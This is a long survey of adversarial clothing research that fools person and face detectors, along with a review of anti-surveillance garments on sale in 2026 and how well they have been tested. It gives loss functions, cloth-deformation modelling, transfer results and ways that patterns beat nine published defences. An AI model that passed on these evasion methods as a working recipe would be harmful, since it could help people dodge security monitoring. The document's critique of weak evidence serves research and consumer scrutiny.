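A person detector scores a large set of candidate boxes spread over the whole picture. YOLOv2, the target of much of the early research, converts the picture into a grid 32 times smaller in each direction and makes five predictions in every cell. A 416 × 416 pixel picture therefore produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. For each box, the network predicts a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class, such as "person" or "dog". Faster R-CNN, another common detector, first scores boxes for objectness, then classifies the contents of the highest-scoring ones.

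A detector generates many overlapping candidate boxes for the same person. It keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards the others as duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. Suppose three boxes around a woman score 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.50. The detector reports the first box. If a pattern on her shirt lowers only the first box's score, to 0.10, the detector reports the second box instead. To hide her, the pattern has to push all three scores below 0.50.

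Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, give this as the reason why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. They compute a pattern P that minimises

the average over pictures and simulated views of [ sum over boxes i of max(sᵢ + 1, 0)² ] + γ · TV(P).

Here sᵢ is the score of box i, and a positive score means that the box contains a person. TV penalises abrupt colour changes, as with the eyeglass frames, and γ sets its weight. Boxes that score 2, 0.5, −0.4 and −3 add 9, 2.25, 0.36 and 0 to the sum. The program therefore gives the most weight to the most confident box and ignores boxes far below the threshold. A pattern on the chest can affect all the boxes around a body because each score depends on a wide area of the picture.

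Most of these studies count a person as detected only if a reported box overlaps the true box enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and usually require at least 0.5. A box around only the wearer's head falls below this threshold, so it counts as a success for the clothing, even though a guard would still see a box on the screen.

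### The cardboard patch

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a square patch, about 40 centimetres wide, for a person to hold in front of the body. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which look alike. People differ in clothing, size and pose, so the team optimised the patch on photographs of many pedestrians. In each round, the program pasted the patch onto the middle of every detected person, with random changes in size, angle, brightness and noise, then adjusted the patch's colours to lower the detector's highest remaining score.

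The team tried lowering the objectness score, the "person" score, or the product of the two. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected when the patch was added to the image file.

| Patch | People detected |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower both scores | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower the objectness score | 26.5% |

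The first figure is 100% by definition, because the team used YOLOv2's own detections as the correct answers. The random patch shows that covering part of the body explains only a small part of the effect. Attacking the "person" score tended to make YOLOv2 detect something else instead of a person. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one.

The team also filmed people holding a printed patch. The patch often hid them from the detector, but only if they held it in the right place. Thys and colleagues give no success rate for this test. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

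### A T-shirt that bends

Cardboard stays flat, while a shirt folds and stretches with every step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured these changes on a real shirt:

1. Print a checkerboard on a T-shirt and film people walking in it. The team used 40 short videos with 2,003 frames.
2. Find the corners of the squares in each frame, up to 128 of them.
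3. Line up two frames and match each corner in one with the nearest corner in the other.
4. Fit a smooth function that moves every corner to its match and estimates how the cloth between the corners moved.

The function is a thin plate spline, named after the way a thin metal sheet bends. For a point p with coordinates x and y, the horizontal shift is

a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + sum over corners i of cᵢ · U(distance from p to corner i), with U(r) = r² log r.

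The first three terms move, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bends. A second function of the same form gives the vertical shift. The program applies these recorded distortions to the pattern while optimising it, so the finished pattern has to work on creased cloth. The team also printed 960 colours on a shirt and used the results to predict how each colour would look on camera.

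The next table gives the success rates from the July 2020 version of the paper. In the physical test, two or three people walked together while one of them wore the shirt.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch made with Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern, without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
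| New pattern, with the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The cloth model added about 20 percentage points in the physical test on each detector. Xu and colleagues also made it easier for the wearer to evade detection by ignoring detections with a confidence below 0.7, whereas Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4.

Even so, the shirt worked only in a narrow range of conditions. It did well when the camera was within 4 metres and no more than 20 degrees to the side, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. Against YOLOv2, it succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran on the spot but in 32% when he sat, because sitting hid part of the pattern. Busy backgrounds had less effect.

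Wu and colleagues found that modelling folds by bending the pattern at random made the optimisation harder and the patterns weaker, even in image files. Xu and colleagues used bends recorded from a moving shirt, which may explain why the two teams' results differed. Even without folds, when Wu and colleagues photographed flat paper figures dressed in flat paper patterns, the patterns lost much of the effect they had in image files. The team attributes most of that loss to the camera's processing, limited resolution and compression.

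### From one detector to another

The designer of a shirt seldom knows which detector a camera system runs. Wu and colleagues tested whether patterns made to fool one detector also fool others. They pasted the patterns onto people in photographs and measured the detectors' average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores are better for the wearer.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
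| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |

Both computed patches transferred, though the one from Faster R-CNN was much weaker on YOLOv3. The grey control patch accounts for about half of the drop on Faster R-CNN.

Patterns transferred much less well between detectors when printed on real clothes. The team photographed one person in several printed shirts at ten locations. Sweatshirts with patterns computed on YOLOv2 fooled that detector about half the time but did poorly against others. Xu and colleagues found weak transfer even in image files, where a shirt pattern computed on one of their two detectors fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames.

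A designer can optimize one pattern against several detectors at once, but has to decide how much weight to give each. When Xu and colleagues averaged the losses from two detectors, the digital success rate was 60% on YOLOv2 and 32% on Faster R-CNN. When they gave more weight to whichever detector the pattern was fooling less, the rates were 53% and 47%. The second pattern is safer for someone who doesn't know which of the two detectors a camera uses.

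### Textures that repeat

A patch on the chest also fails when the wearer turns, because the camera sees only a strip of it. Covering the shirt with copies of the patch only partly solves the problem, since the camera may see the edges of several copies but no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, wanted a fabric that would fool a detector whichever piece of it the camera saw.

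They first trained a network to turn a grid of random numbers into a pattern that lowers the detector's scores. The network applies the same small filters everywhere, so a larger grid produces a larger pattern in the same style. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the best small grid to repeat. The grid wraps around, so its right edge continues into its left and its bottom into its top. In each round, the program cut out a random window, which could run across an edge, and adjusted the grid to make that window more effective.

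In image files, randomly chosen pieces of the new texture lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 36. Pieces cut from repeated copies of the cardboard patch lowered it only to 83.

For the physical test, three people turned in a circle 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors. Hu and colleagues averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, so that the result would depend less on the choice of threshold. The T-shirt evaded YOLOv2 in 74% of frames, a dress in 89%, a skirt in 29%, and clothing with random colours in 9%. The T-shirt worked almost every time from the front and back but less well from the side, where less fabric is visible. The T-shirt's success rate fell from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres.

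T-shirt patterns computed on YOLOv2 never hid anyone from Faster R-CNN, while those computed on Faster R-CNN evaded YOLOv2 in 62% of frames. Wu and colleagues had found that YOLO patterns transferred better, so neither direction is reliably better. The team also improved the YOLOv3 results by halving the size of the video frames. YOLOv3 has separate branches that detect people of different sizes, and the texture worked mainly against one of them, so the resizing brought the wearers into that branch's range.

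### Optimising over a whole walk

A shirt that hides its wearer in most frames may still fail at some point in every step. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimise a shirt, trousers and a hat over complete walking videos. They simulate a walking man, use a neural network to predict how fabrics from light to heavy would move on him, and place the camera 4 metres away, looking down at him. The loss gives each frame t a weight of

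wₜ = exp(2Lₜ) / sum over all frames k of exp(2Lₖ),

where Lₜ is the detector's confidence in that frame. If the confidence in three frames is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are about 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62. The program therefore concentrates on the moments when the wearer is easiest to detect.

The team computed the pattern on YOLOv3, printed the clothes and recorded 200 real video clips. The first two columns give the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer. The last column gives the share of real clips in which it missed the wearer in every frame.

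| Clothing | Frames, simulated | Frames, real | Whole clips, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 94.7% | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without optimising over whole videos | 86.1% | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Without the cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Realistic cloth again made a large difference, which supports Xu and colleagues' approach. Zhou and colleagues think the hat matters because detectors rely heavily on the head to find a person. Their clothes also transferred better than earlier ones, succeeding in 84% of real frames on YOLOv8 and 63% on Deformable DETR, a transformer.

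### Nine defences and one outfit

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN, most of them designed for patches. Patch size affected how well the defences worked, which is relevant to clothing because it covers more of the body than a patch. FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network, kept average precision above 53 against a patch of the usual size, compared with 37 for the undefended detector. It gave no significant advantage against a patch 1.5 times as wide and computed with the defence in mind.

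The team computed one outfit's pattern on the undefended detector and another's on three versions at once: the undefended detector, an adversarially trained one and one with FNC. Two people wore the printed outfits and turned in a circle. The table shows how often each outfit hid them.

| Defence | What it does | First outfit | Outfit computed on three versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
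| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on faint noise | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Removes areas with unusually varied pixels | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS | Tones down areas with sharp changes of colour | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| UDF | Adds a computed frame to the picture | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | Finds areas with varied pixels and paints over them | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | Finds a suspected patch and limits strong signals there | 92.2% | 94.5% |
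| FNC | Limits strong signals everywhere | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| SAC | Uses a trained model to find and erase patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Uses a trained model to find patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |

SAC and NAPGuard had the same results as no defence, which suggests that they never detected the clothes as a patch. In simulation, SAC also lowered average precision for people in randomly coloured clothes from 88.5 to 48.5, probably because it erased harmless patterns.

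Adversarial training almost completely stopped the first outfit from hiding its wearers, even though the training used noise of at most 4/255. Similar training had done little to protect face recognisers from eyeglass frames. But the first outfit had not been designed to fool the adversarially trained detector, and one that was designed for that detector hid its wearers in 76.6% of frames.

The second outfit also beat IDBD and LGS, which the designers had not included, and the reason is less obvious. Patterns computed against adversarially trained networks may have larger and smoother shapes, which a filter that searches for sharp detail is less likely to detect.

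The test was small. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames, and both wearers were between 178 and 188 centimetres tall. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing an ordinary outfit on a wearer, though random textures barely affected the undefended detector in simulation. The defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, and most also worked better at a distance. From the front at 4 metres, the second outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. As far as the team knows, nobody has designed adversarial training for detectors specifically against physical attacks, so an operator who trained a detector on pictures of patterned clothing might do better.

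### Thermal cameras

Many surveillance systems add a thermal camera, which records body heat instead of reflected light. Everything printed on a shirt has nearly the same temperature, so a colour pattern that fools an ordinary camera hardly appears in a thermal picture. To fool both, the clothing must also change the heat pattern that the thermal camera records.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, which appeared at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, describe a black T-shirt with a pattern that the wearer can switch on. The shirt has four layers:

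- The outer layer contains a black dye that turns transparent at about 30°C.
- Below it is the printed colour pattern.
- Thin silicone heating pads, powered by a portable battery, warm the dye and form a shape that the thermal camera records.
- The fabric at the back insulates the wearer from the heat.

The shirt takes up to 50 seconds to change. The team first searched for a polygon that hides the wearer from a thermal detector when it appears as a warm shape on the body. They then computed colours inside that polygon to fool an ordinary detector.

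In digital tests, the patterns hid 80% to 89% of people in a set of infrared images but only 38% to 54% in a set of visible-light photographs, depending on the detector. In physical tests, Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80%, which is hard to interpret because they do not say how many people wore the shirt or separate the results by camera. They made shirts from the ten patterns that did best digitally, which may partly explain why the physical rate is higher than the digital rates for visible light.

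Unlike most patterned clothing, the shirt looks ordinary until the wearer needs the pattern. But the pattern covers only the front of the body and works only when viewed within about 35 degrees of straight on. On a hot day, the dye could turn transparent by itself unless the manufacturer chose a higher switching temperature.

In *Physical adversarial clothing evades visible-thermal detectors via non-overlapping RGB-T pattern*, from the same conference, Zhu and colleagues instead put the visible and thermal patterns on separate parts of the clothing, according to the title. This is presumably so that the material that changes the thermal image does not cover the printed colours.

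### Newer detectors and longer distances

Old patterns do badly against newer detectors. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on a simulated person against YOLOv5. The 2019 cardboard patch hid the person in 12.6% of pictures, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. Their own design hid the person in 97.5%. It is made of small camouflage tiles that fit together, and they optimised both the tiles and their arrangement.

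Much of that improvement comes from covering more of the body. When the team repeated the 2019 patch over the whole outfit, its success rate rose to 62.1%. Hu and colleagues' texture reached 96.9%. The tiles' main advantage is therefore that they look like ordinary camouflage.

A tile pattern computed on YOLOv8 also hid the simulated person from YOLO26, a detector released in 2026, in 63.2% of pictures. This test was digital, but it suggests that a new detector will weaken a good pattern without always making it useless. In the physical test, Wang and colleagues' clothes succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

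Distance reduces the effect of even the best designs. In simulation, between 3 and 9 metres, the tiles' success rate fell from 95.9% to 60.8%, while the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% because the detector misses more small figures whatever they wear. The computed pattern's contribution therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29.

The maximum distance at which a patterned shirt works depends on the camera. Xu and colleagues shrank their videos to 416 by 416 pixels, and their shirt was no longer clearly visible beyond 7 metres. Long and colleagues filmed at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with a drone camera, and their shirt still worked at 30 metres. A sharper camera or a longer lens can capture the pattern from farther away, but it also gives the detector a better view of the wearer's head and legs.

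### One detection may be enough

Movement makes complete concealment much harder. In *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), a garment whose printed pattern accounted for wrinkles and body shape evaded YOLOv2 in up to 100% of physical tests when the wearer stood still and 77% when they moved.

Surveillance software often links detections from successive frames into a track, so it can follow a person through short gaps in detection. Zhou and colleagues' clothes hid the wearer in 86% of real frames, but the detector found the wearer at least once in about 60% of the clips, which would set off an alarm that reacts to a single detection. The studies described here measured missed frames or clips, not whether a tracker lost the wearer, so their success rates may overstate how well the clothes work against trackers.

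Wu and colleagues also point out that their patterns leave the face, hands and legs uncovered, so a face detector running on the whole frame can still find the wearer. Some systems may save computation by looking for faces only inside the boxes that a person detector draws. A shirt that hides the wearer from the person detector in such a system would also keep the face from being checked, but the wearer usually cannot find out which kind of system a camera feeds.

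## Anti-surveillance clothing on sale in 2026 and how wearables are tested

By 2026, several small companies and artists were selling or exhibiting clothes meant to confuse surveillance software. Most of the evidence about these clothes comes from their makers. To judge a garment, a buyer would need to know how many people wore it in front of a real camera, and how often the software missed the same people in ordinary clothes.

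### The noRecognition project

One of the most widely reported products of the year came from noRecognition, a project run by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist in Kansas City. According to *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026), Swearingen had the idea when he was considering going to a protest rally and worried that cameras might be used to list who attended. The wearer still appears on video, but the software is supposed to miss the person entirely or detect the person but not the face.

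A face recogniser processes only the cropped face, so a T-shirt can prevent recognition only by making an earlier detector fail. A scarf pulled up over the chin can also affect the recogniser directly, because part of its pattern is inside the crop.

Swearingen finds his patterns by automated trial and error. His program takes a picture of someone in plain clothes, replaces the plain shirt with a patterned one and runs the detection models again. If a model still detects the person, the program changes the pattern and repeats the test, according to the technology news site TechSpot. *DarkCogswell* (2026), the amateur radio blog hamradio.my's summary of the project's research pages, describes two groups of computers. One group follows gradients, as the designers of the eyeglass frames did, and the other combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search similar to Harvey's genetic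 algorithm. The program also penalises abrupt colour changes and colours that a textile printer cannot produce.

The blog lists eleven models:

| Task | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Finding people | YOLOv8n, YOLOv5s, SSD-MobileNetV2, ResNet34-SSD, and a YOLOv5 model taken from a surveillance camera |
| Finding faces | InsightFace, FaceNet-MTCNN, MTCNN, RetinaFace |
| Recognising faces | ArcFace, FaceNet |

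Of the eleven algorithms TechSpot calls open-source detectors, two are actually recognisers and one came from a camera. Three belong to the YOLO family and two appear to be versions of MTCNN, so success against all eleven is less varied evidence than success against eleven unrelated algorithms would be.

The model from the camera is the most interesting of them because it gives Swearingen white-box access to a model in actual use. According to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), Swearingen extracted the YOLOv5 file from cameras made by Flock Safety, whose number plate readers are used in thousands of American communities. Swearingen therefore needs no surrogate, at least until the company replaces the model.

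The link between these tests and other companies' products is weaker. Price, in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, writes that Swearingen tests against the same model architectures used in Clearview AI's software, Axon's police body cameras and Palantir's systems. But two networks with the same architecture can have different parameters, and the companies choose their own thresholds and processing. So Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* goes too far in concluding that patterns which beat the public models can also fool Axon cameras and devices running Clearview AI.

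Reports that the project has "defeated" all eleven models may refer to different patterns for different models, such as one for YOLOv5 and another for RetinaFace. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East, in *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me", and that he was still looking for one pattern that works across many models. Someone wearing a single shirt past an unknown camera needs that universal pattern.

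### What 31 million trials can show

Swearingen has run about 31.7 million digital tests. He told Wilmore that the work would have taken about seven years on his home computer, but took three months on a larger one built with support from a Kansas City start-up programme.

The number of trials measures how hard the program searched, not the sample size. In a very large search, some useless patterns will do well by luck. Suppose a detector misses people in 10% of pictures whatever they wear, and the program tries each pattern on 20 pictures. A useless pattern will hide the person in two of the 20 on average. But if the program tries a million useless patterns, about 400 will hide the person in eight or more pictures. A designer who kept only those 400 would believe that they worked at least 40% of the time, but they would hide the person in only about 10% of new pictures.

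The remedy is to choose the patterns on one set of people and test them on another. hamradio.my reports that noRecognition does this, scoring its patterns only on people not used in the optimisation. The blog also describes recording results over several camera angles and poses and reporting the worst. Under this rule, a pattern that hid its wearer 90% of the time from the front, 70% from behind and 20% from the side would score 20%, although its average is 60%.

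### Subtracting the score of a plain black garment

In the blog's most specific result, patterns covering the whole garment hid the person in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%) against the YOLOv5 model taken from a camera. Against the public YOLOv5s, the figure was 90%. Both results come from digital simulation.

If the 240 tests were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 55% and 68%. The range should be wider if many of the tests show the same few people from different angles.

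Some of those 148 misses may have nothing to do with the pattern. Detectors miss some people anyway, and a large garment of any colour can hide the outline of the arms and waist. The project therefore repeats each test with a plain black garment that covers exactly the same area, and calculates

effect of the pattern = share hidden in the patterned garment − share hidden in the black garment.

In the blog's example, the black garment hides 10% of people and the patterned one hides 65%, so the pattern itself adds 55 percentage points. A result of zero would mean the pattern worked no better than plain black, and a negative result would mean it made detection easier.

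The 61.7% appears to be the score before subtraction, and the blog doesn't give a score for the black garment. The table uses invented black-garment scores to show how much the result depends on the missing number.

| Hidden in plain black | Hidden in the pattern | Effect of the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 of 240 (10.0%) | 148 of 240 (61.7%) | 51.7 points |
| 72 of 240 (30.0%) | 148 of 240 (61.7%) | 31.7 points |
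| 120 of 240 (50.0%) | 148 of 240 (61.7%) | 11.7 points |

The higher figures are possible, since a plain grey patch caused about half the drop in Wu and colleagues' digital test on Faster R-CNN.

Subtracting the score for black clothing is good practice, though many sellers and some researchers skip it, but black is only one possible control. Black clothing stands out against a white wall and is hard to see at night, so its score depends on the scene. A comparison with black also can't show whether the program's particular pattern matters or whether any busy print would work as well. To find that out, the tester needs a garment with random shapes in the same colours.

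Both numbers matter to a buyer. If a plain black hoodie hid people half the time, the printed one would still hide them 61.7% of the time, but the plain one would be nearly as effective and much less conspicuous.

### From simulation to fabric

In June 2026, much of the work was still in simulation, and Swearingen told Wilmore he hoped to test the patterns in front of real cameras by August. In August, he presented the project at Black Hat and Def Con, two security conferences in Las Vegas.

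At Def Con, he and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. TechSpot reports that he told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." Donut Media planned to publish a video.

| Test | Where | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patterned garment, YOLOv5 model from a camera | Simulation | Person hidden in 148 of 240 tests |
| Patterned garment, YOLOv5s | Simulation | Person hidden in 90% of tests |
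| Patterned Toyota Yaris, Flock camera | Def Con, August 2026 | Swearingen's statement that it worked |

The car is evidence that a printed pattern can be tried against a commercial camera, but TechSpot doesn't report the number of passes or a result for the same car without the wrap. A camera that misses one car in five would also miss an unwrapped Yaris fairly often. The result is also weak evidence about shirts, which crease at every step, unlike a large, rigid car door. The shirt that Xu and colleagues printed in 2019 had a success rate about a quarter lower when people wore it than in digital tests. The wrap also doesn't protect the driver if the camera's software reads the number plate without first finding the car.

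Price's preview of the Black Hat talk describes a plan to hold printed fabric in front of a camera on stage and show ten models failing in real time. This would be closer to the test a buyer needs, although a stage has steady light and a short, known distance to the camera. None of these accounts gives a success rate for people walking past a camera in the printed clothes. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) calls the results promising but reports significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

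Distance is one likely cause of such gaps. According to hamradio.my, a pattern optimised for a frame of 640 by 640 pixels loses its fine detail when the wearer is 50 metres from a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel camera. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, the picture is about 58 metres wide at that distance, so each pixel covers 3 centimetres and a shirt 50 centimetres wide is about 17 pixels across. If the software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels wide, the shirt is between five and six pixels across, which is too few to show anything but broad blocks of colour.

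### What the buyers get

The crowdfunding campaign started with a goal of $5,000. By 4 September 2026, the day before it closed, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103, according to rawveg.

Fast Company Middle East lists a T-shirt, a sweatshirt, a neck gaiter, stickers and patches, each in a run of 50. Most of the patterns are repeating tiles, like Hu and colleagues' 2022 texture, partly because a tiled pattern survives when the fabric is cut.

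Each item has a pattern generated for one person, which makes it harder for a camera company to defeat every buyer's clothing by training its detector on one design. But a test of one hoodie is then only indirect evidence about another. The project would need to test a random selection of the patterns it sells, because an average of its best patterns would overstate how well the rest work.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies cannot train on them. ICTjournal's *Comment des T-shirts à motifs peuvent tromper la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) gives the same reason. Secrecy may delay a countermeasure, but it probably won't prevent one, because a company can buy a hoodie and train on its pattern. It can also generate patterns against its own detector and train on those, much as Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik did for face recognisers. Secrecy also prevents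 outsiders from checking the patterns behind the project's strongest results.

A fair test of the fabric tube compares it with a plain one, because any tube worn over the mouth and nose hides half of the face, whatever is printed on it.

Swearingen also has two aims that may conflict. He told Wilmore that he wants a scarf that the person in the next seat would not recognise as anti-surveillance clothing. TechSpot reports that he wants patterns large and clear enough to work at a distance, but the large, clear shapes that show up better on camera are also noticeable to people.

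### Cap_able and Simon Weckert

The Italian label Cap_able knits its patterns into the fabric instead of printing them. Its co-founder, Rachele Didero, said in CONE's *Opacity Is a Right* that people can refuse cookies on a website but may not know there is a camera in the street. She wanted a legal form of physical protection.

In 2023, Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported Cap_able's claim that its clothes make the wearer invisible to facial recognition, and a reply from NtechLab, a face recognition company, that its technology works anyway. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, and they may be describing different tasks. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, Cap_able tests its clothes on YOLO, which detects people but does not identify them.

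The artist Simon Weckert developed the pattern for his Digital Camouflage shirt in what he calls an adversarial loop. He generated a candidate, measured how confidently a detector still found the person, adjusted the pattern and repeated this "until the confidence collapses", he told Dezeen (*Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*). The process needs only the detector's scores, so it works without access to the model's parameters. It ends when one detector fails, but a second detector might still find the person with full confidence.

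Koebler (2026) watched a demonstration of the shirt for *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. This is better evidence than a seller's claims, but it cannot establish a success rate.

### A reporter's test of clothes on sale

For the Mozilla review, a reporter in Paris bought or borrowed products from several brands and tested them against an Imou home security camera. She set the camera's app to notify her when it detected a human, walked past in her own clothes, and then walked past in each product. The camera did not detect her in any of the garments from AntiAI Clothing or any of the four products from Yelo Pomelo.

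Reflectacles, a brand of glasses that block, absorb or reflect infrared light, did not stop the notification, but they did stop her iPhone from recognising her face and a colleague's Windows computer from recognising his. The results fit the design of the glasses, which cover too little of the body to affect a person detector but interfere with the infrared light that face unlocking often depends on.

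The clothes then failed against pose estimation, which locates body parts such as the shoulders, elbows and knees instead of drawing one box around the person. A patterned jumper leaves the head and legs visible, and arm movement still shows where the elbows are. An operator could run a pose model alongside an ordinary detector.

This test used real products and an ordinary camera, which few academic studies do. But it had one wearer and one camera, and a walk in ordinary clothes is only a partial control. A plain garment of the same shape would have shown whether the print was responsible, and repeated walks how often the app fails to send a notification for other reasons.

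Prices ranged from $8 for a mask to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment. The results give no evidence that the more expensive clothes work better.

### The experts' cautions

Hill (2026) reports in the July *Guardian* article *‘Adversarial clothing’* that companies now find it easier to put such patterns into clothes they can sell. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, thinks one celebrity wearing them at a high-profile event could make them mainstream. The experts in the article are more cautious and say a pattern's effect depends on the surveillance system and the conditions.

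An expert named Bell, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), says "none of these products are tried and tested". Bell says many surveillance technologies still work despite a little resistance, but values the clothes as a visible statement by consumers. Bruce Schneier, the security researcher who runs the blog, worries that they are mostly "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He sees no reason to trust the technology without serious testing.

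Like dazzle makeup, an anti-surveillance hoodie can work as a protest without working as a disguise. Someone who wears it to avoid being identified could be worse off than in ordinary clothes, because she may walk past cameras she would otherwise have avoided.

### Shirts printed with faces

Some clothes, like Harvey's decoy fabric, are designed to make the software detect too many faces instead of too few. Swearingen tried shirts printed with dozens of human faces and abandoned them, according to rawveg.

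The simplest version is a shirt printed with a realistic photograph of a face. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues in Germany tested this design in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2023). They made 100 shirts and collected about 1,600 images of people wearing them. Face detectors found the printed faces more than 99% of the time.

A shirt printed with a face does little to hide its wearer, because a modern detector can report several faces in one frame and so finds both the printed face and the wearer's own. The wearer gains only if the system keeps a single face. For example, if a gate's software processes only the largest face, it will process a printed face 25 centimetres wide instead of the wearer's, which is 15 centimetres wide.

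The same result is more worrying for impersonation. The printed face can belong to a real person, and the system may match it to that person's stored embedding. The wearer needs no access to the recogniser and no computed pattern. This could also cause trouble for the person in the photograph, because the system may record them somewhere they have never been.

The countermeasure relies on depth. On a real head, the nose is closer to the camera than the cheeks, and the ears are further back. A printed face has the shape of the chest underneath it. Ibsen and colleagues compare statistics from an image's depth map, which gives the distance to each point, with those from real faces. They add a second check that learns only from pictures of real faces and flags anything unusual, so it does not need examples of every kind of shirt. Not all existing attack detectors, which were trained on common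 collections of printed photographs and masks, worked well on the shirts.

The depth check would not stop a noRecognition hoodie, because a pattern that hides the wearer gives the software no false face to examine.

### How many people took part

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed the physical tests in seven papers on attacks that involve people. Where they could establish the number of participants, it was between 1 and 10. They found that the papers gave little detail about participants and often treated the physical test as an afterthought or a demonstration. They consider this a safety problem as well as a scientific one, because people can be harmed if they rely on a method that works only for the researchers.

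A garment that hides everyone who tries it in a small test may still fail often in the wider population. The table shows the highest failure rate that would still produce a test with no failures one time in twenty.

| People tested, all hidden | Possible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Extra video of the same people helps less than one might expect. If each of n frames comes from someone filmed m times, and the results for two frames of the same person have a correlation of ρ, the frames are worth about

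n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ten people, 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 frames are worth about 20. A study that reports success "in 86% of frames" may therefore know that figure far less precisely than the number of frames implies.

The people who wear the clothing in a test also have to vary in age, sex and build. A test on ten tall men in their twenties cannot show whether a shirt works for a short woman of 60, whose body fills less of the frame and bends the fabric differently.

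### Studies that meet the criticisms

Several later studies did much better, mostly with things worn on the face.

| Study | People | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zolfi and colleagues, printed mask, 2021 | 15 men and 15 women | Bare face, plain mask, random colours, printed lower faces |
| Guetta and colleagues, makeup, 2021 | 10 men and 10 women | No makeup, random makeup |
| *Adversarial Camouflage*, face paint, 2026 | 20, from four broad ethnic groups | No paint, random pattern |
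| Petrelli and colleagues, coverings and lights, 2026 | 22 white, 9 brown and 8 black participants | Bare face, or the same device switched off |
| Hu and colleagues, clothing, 2022 | 3 | Random colours |
| Zhang and colleagues, clothing, 2025 | 2 | No ordinary outfit reported |

The printed mask study has the best controls. The makeup study also meets the main criticisms, though all its participants were between 20 and 28. The paint study shows why physical tests matter, because the paint did far worse on skin than in simulation. Clothing research still has the weakness that Albert and colleagues described. The two clothing studies in the table tested their patterns carefully on detectors, but on very few people.

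### Petrelli's test of designed wearables

Petrelli and colleagues worked as designers. They made objects, tried them on themselves, and kept those that were safe and practical enough for volunteers. Because they did not compute their patterns from a recogniser's gradients, their study tests what a person can achieve with fabric, lights and goggles, without access to a model.

Repeating the test in 2024 with the newer QMagFace was especially useful, because the 2023 results alone would have made the face covering printed with lines look like a strong disguise.

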